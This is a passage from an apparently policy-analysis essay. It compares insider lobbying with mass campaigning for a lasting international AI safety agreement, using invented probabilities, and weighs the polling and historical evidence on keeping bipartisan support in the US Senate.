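To use invented numbers, suppose the insider approach has a 10 percent chance of producing an agreement, and any agreement it produces has an 80 percent chance of surviving. Suppose also that a mass campaign raises the chance of getting an agreement to 30 percent but divides the parties, which cuts the chance of survival to 40 percent. The insider approach then has an 8 percent chance of producing a lasting agreement (0.10 × 0.80), and the campaign has a 12 percent chance (0.30 × 0.40).

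The campaign is better whenever

chance of agreement with the campaign ÷ chance without it > chance of survival without the campaign ÷ chance with it

In this example, the campaign makes an agreement three times as likely but halves its chance of surviving, so a lasting agreement is 1.5 times as likely with the campaign as without it. The campaign would make no difference to those odds if it only doubled the chance of an agreement, or if the agreement's chance of surviving fell to about 27 percent.

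| Invented case | Chance of an agreement | Chance that it survives | Chance of a lasting agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider approach | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Mass campaign | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Mass campaign that only doubles the chance of an agreement | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Insider approach, but the parties divide anyway | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Smaller cross-party campaign | 20% | 70% | 14% |

The comparison depends mainly on how much the campaign raises the chance of an agreement, which is also the assumption with the least evidence. The Iran and Paris agreements give at least a rough idea of how badly a partisan promise can fare, but there is no comparable evidence that a mass movement triples the odds of a treaty. Public campaigning helped the chemical weapons treaty in 1997, but two years later supporters of the nuclear test ban demanded a Senate vote and lost it.

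Foreign governments can also lower the chance that a campaign leads to an agreement. A partner with as much to lose as to gain would refuse an agreement with only a 40 percent chance of surviving. If the campaign would have produced an agreement 30 percent of the time, but partners refused to sign in a third of those cases, the figure would drop to 20 percent and the campaign would lose its advantage. The starting figure of 30 percent leaves out this worry about credible commitments unless it already allows for such refusals.

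The choice also depends on how long the agreement has to last. If the survival figures cover three elections, the formula used earlier for foreign partners implies that the campaign raises the opposing party's chance of leaving the agreement after it wins an election, from about 14 percent to 53 percent. Over a single election, the campaign would have a 22 percent chance of producing an agreement that survives, compared with 9 percent for the insider approach. Over five elections, the insider approach would have a slightly better chance, at 6.9 percent compared with 6.5. Someone who expects the most dangerous period to come within a few years therefore has a stronger reason to campaign than someone who thinks the limits must hold for decades.

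The calculation so far treats an agreement that later collapses as no worse than no agreement. The mass campaign has an 18 percent chance of producing such an agreement, compared with 2 percent for the insider approach. A collapse could do harm by, for example, making China unwilling to negotiate again. If that harm were a quarter as large as the benefit of a lasting agreement, the two strategies would be equally good. But an agreement that collapses after eight years may have prevented some harm before then, which favors the campaign.

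Campaigners disagree mainly about the last two rows of the table. If the parties will divide anyway, the insider approach loses half its value, and even a crude mass campaign looks better. If a cross-party campaign can raise the chance of an agreement without making that agreement much less likely to last, it beats both alternatives, even though it only doubles the chance of getting one.

### Could campaigners keep support in both parties?

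Idaho's bill on risk-assessment software passed easily once its sponsor dropped the subject of racial bias, which gives some support to the idea that a narrower cause divides people less. But limiting a campaign to AI risk and avoiding subjects like immigration can't remove the parties' disagreement over formal regulation and international coordination, or stop opponents from presenting AI safety as a left-wing cause.

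Discipline also has a drawback if it means talking only about extinction, the message that has mobilized the fewest people. PauseAI's American branch has a sensible compromise. Felix de Simone told Transformer that it welcomes people who worry about AI for any reason, provided they support the group's proposed solutions. Rogers similarly attributes the climate movement's cohesion to the shared aim of limiting warming, which united many groups that disagreed about tactics. With a single demand, a pastor and a union organizer can join the same rally. That coalition is harder to sustain if, as Leicht expects, the demand has to keep changing.

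The quotations that Toscano and Stone tested suggest that a Republican senator may be able to win support for caution about AI. Sixty percent of voters agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI should cultivate moral discernment, and 44 percent agreed with the Republican Josh Hawley that AI threatens working people. Fewer voters agreed with the more optimistic statements. Thirty-eight percent agreed with Altman's statement about faster scientific progress, 35 percent with the former White House adviser David Sacks's call to cut red tape, and 32 percent with Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation.

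But the researchers hid the speakers' names, so they tested only the words, and the Pope's words are hard to disagree with. The result is still useful to a conservative campaigner because it shows that an attack on a rich elite can be popular without a party label. It can't show whether Hawley's name would win over Republicans or drive away Democrats.

Evidence from other subjects suggests that the messenger matters. *How to craft the perfect climate change message* reports that, in an experiment by the polling firm Focaldata, changing the messenger had a much larger effect than changing the message. In the Australian experiment, Malcolm Turnbull's support for emissions trading moved Coalition voters toward the policy and Labor voters away from it by similar amounts, which narrowed the partisan gap without adding much to total support. That result helps a campaign that needs 67 senators a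 lot, but not one that wants the largest possible crowd. One prominent conservative is probably not enough, however, since John McCain failed to move Republicans on climate.

Campaigners could run a separate campaign for each party. A comment that Transformer published under its article argues that both mass unemployment and extinction could alarm the populist right if campaigners used its own language and priorities. The comment doesn't test this, but draws an analogy with the part Trump supporters played in stopping a plan to sell public land. Toscano and Stone's experiment gives better evidence for part of the idea. In the 17 states where Trump did best, Republican voters said they would turn against a Republican candidate who wanted to block state AI laws, while those in the states where he did worst preferred such a candidate. A conservative campaign for AI safety may therefore do better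 in Tennessee than in California, and Republican members of Congress from safe seats have the most reason to listen to it.

Spending money in both parties does not guarantee allies in both. Public First did so, and most of the Republicans it backed lost in November. Humans First instead organizes conservatives and employs McCoy to work with the left.

The 1997 campaign for the chemical weapons treaty is probably the best precedent for this approach. Its supporters, from retired generals to peace groups, had different reasons but all asked senators for the same vote. Separate campaigns on AI would lose that advantage if the one aimed at Democrats promised to rein in Trump's billionaire friends while the one aimed at Republicans promised to beat China. Both audiences might support new rules for AI companies, but neither would have heard a reason to keep an agreement with Beijing that the other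 party had signed.
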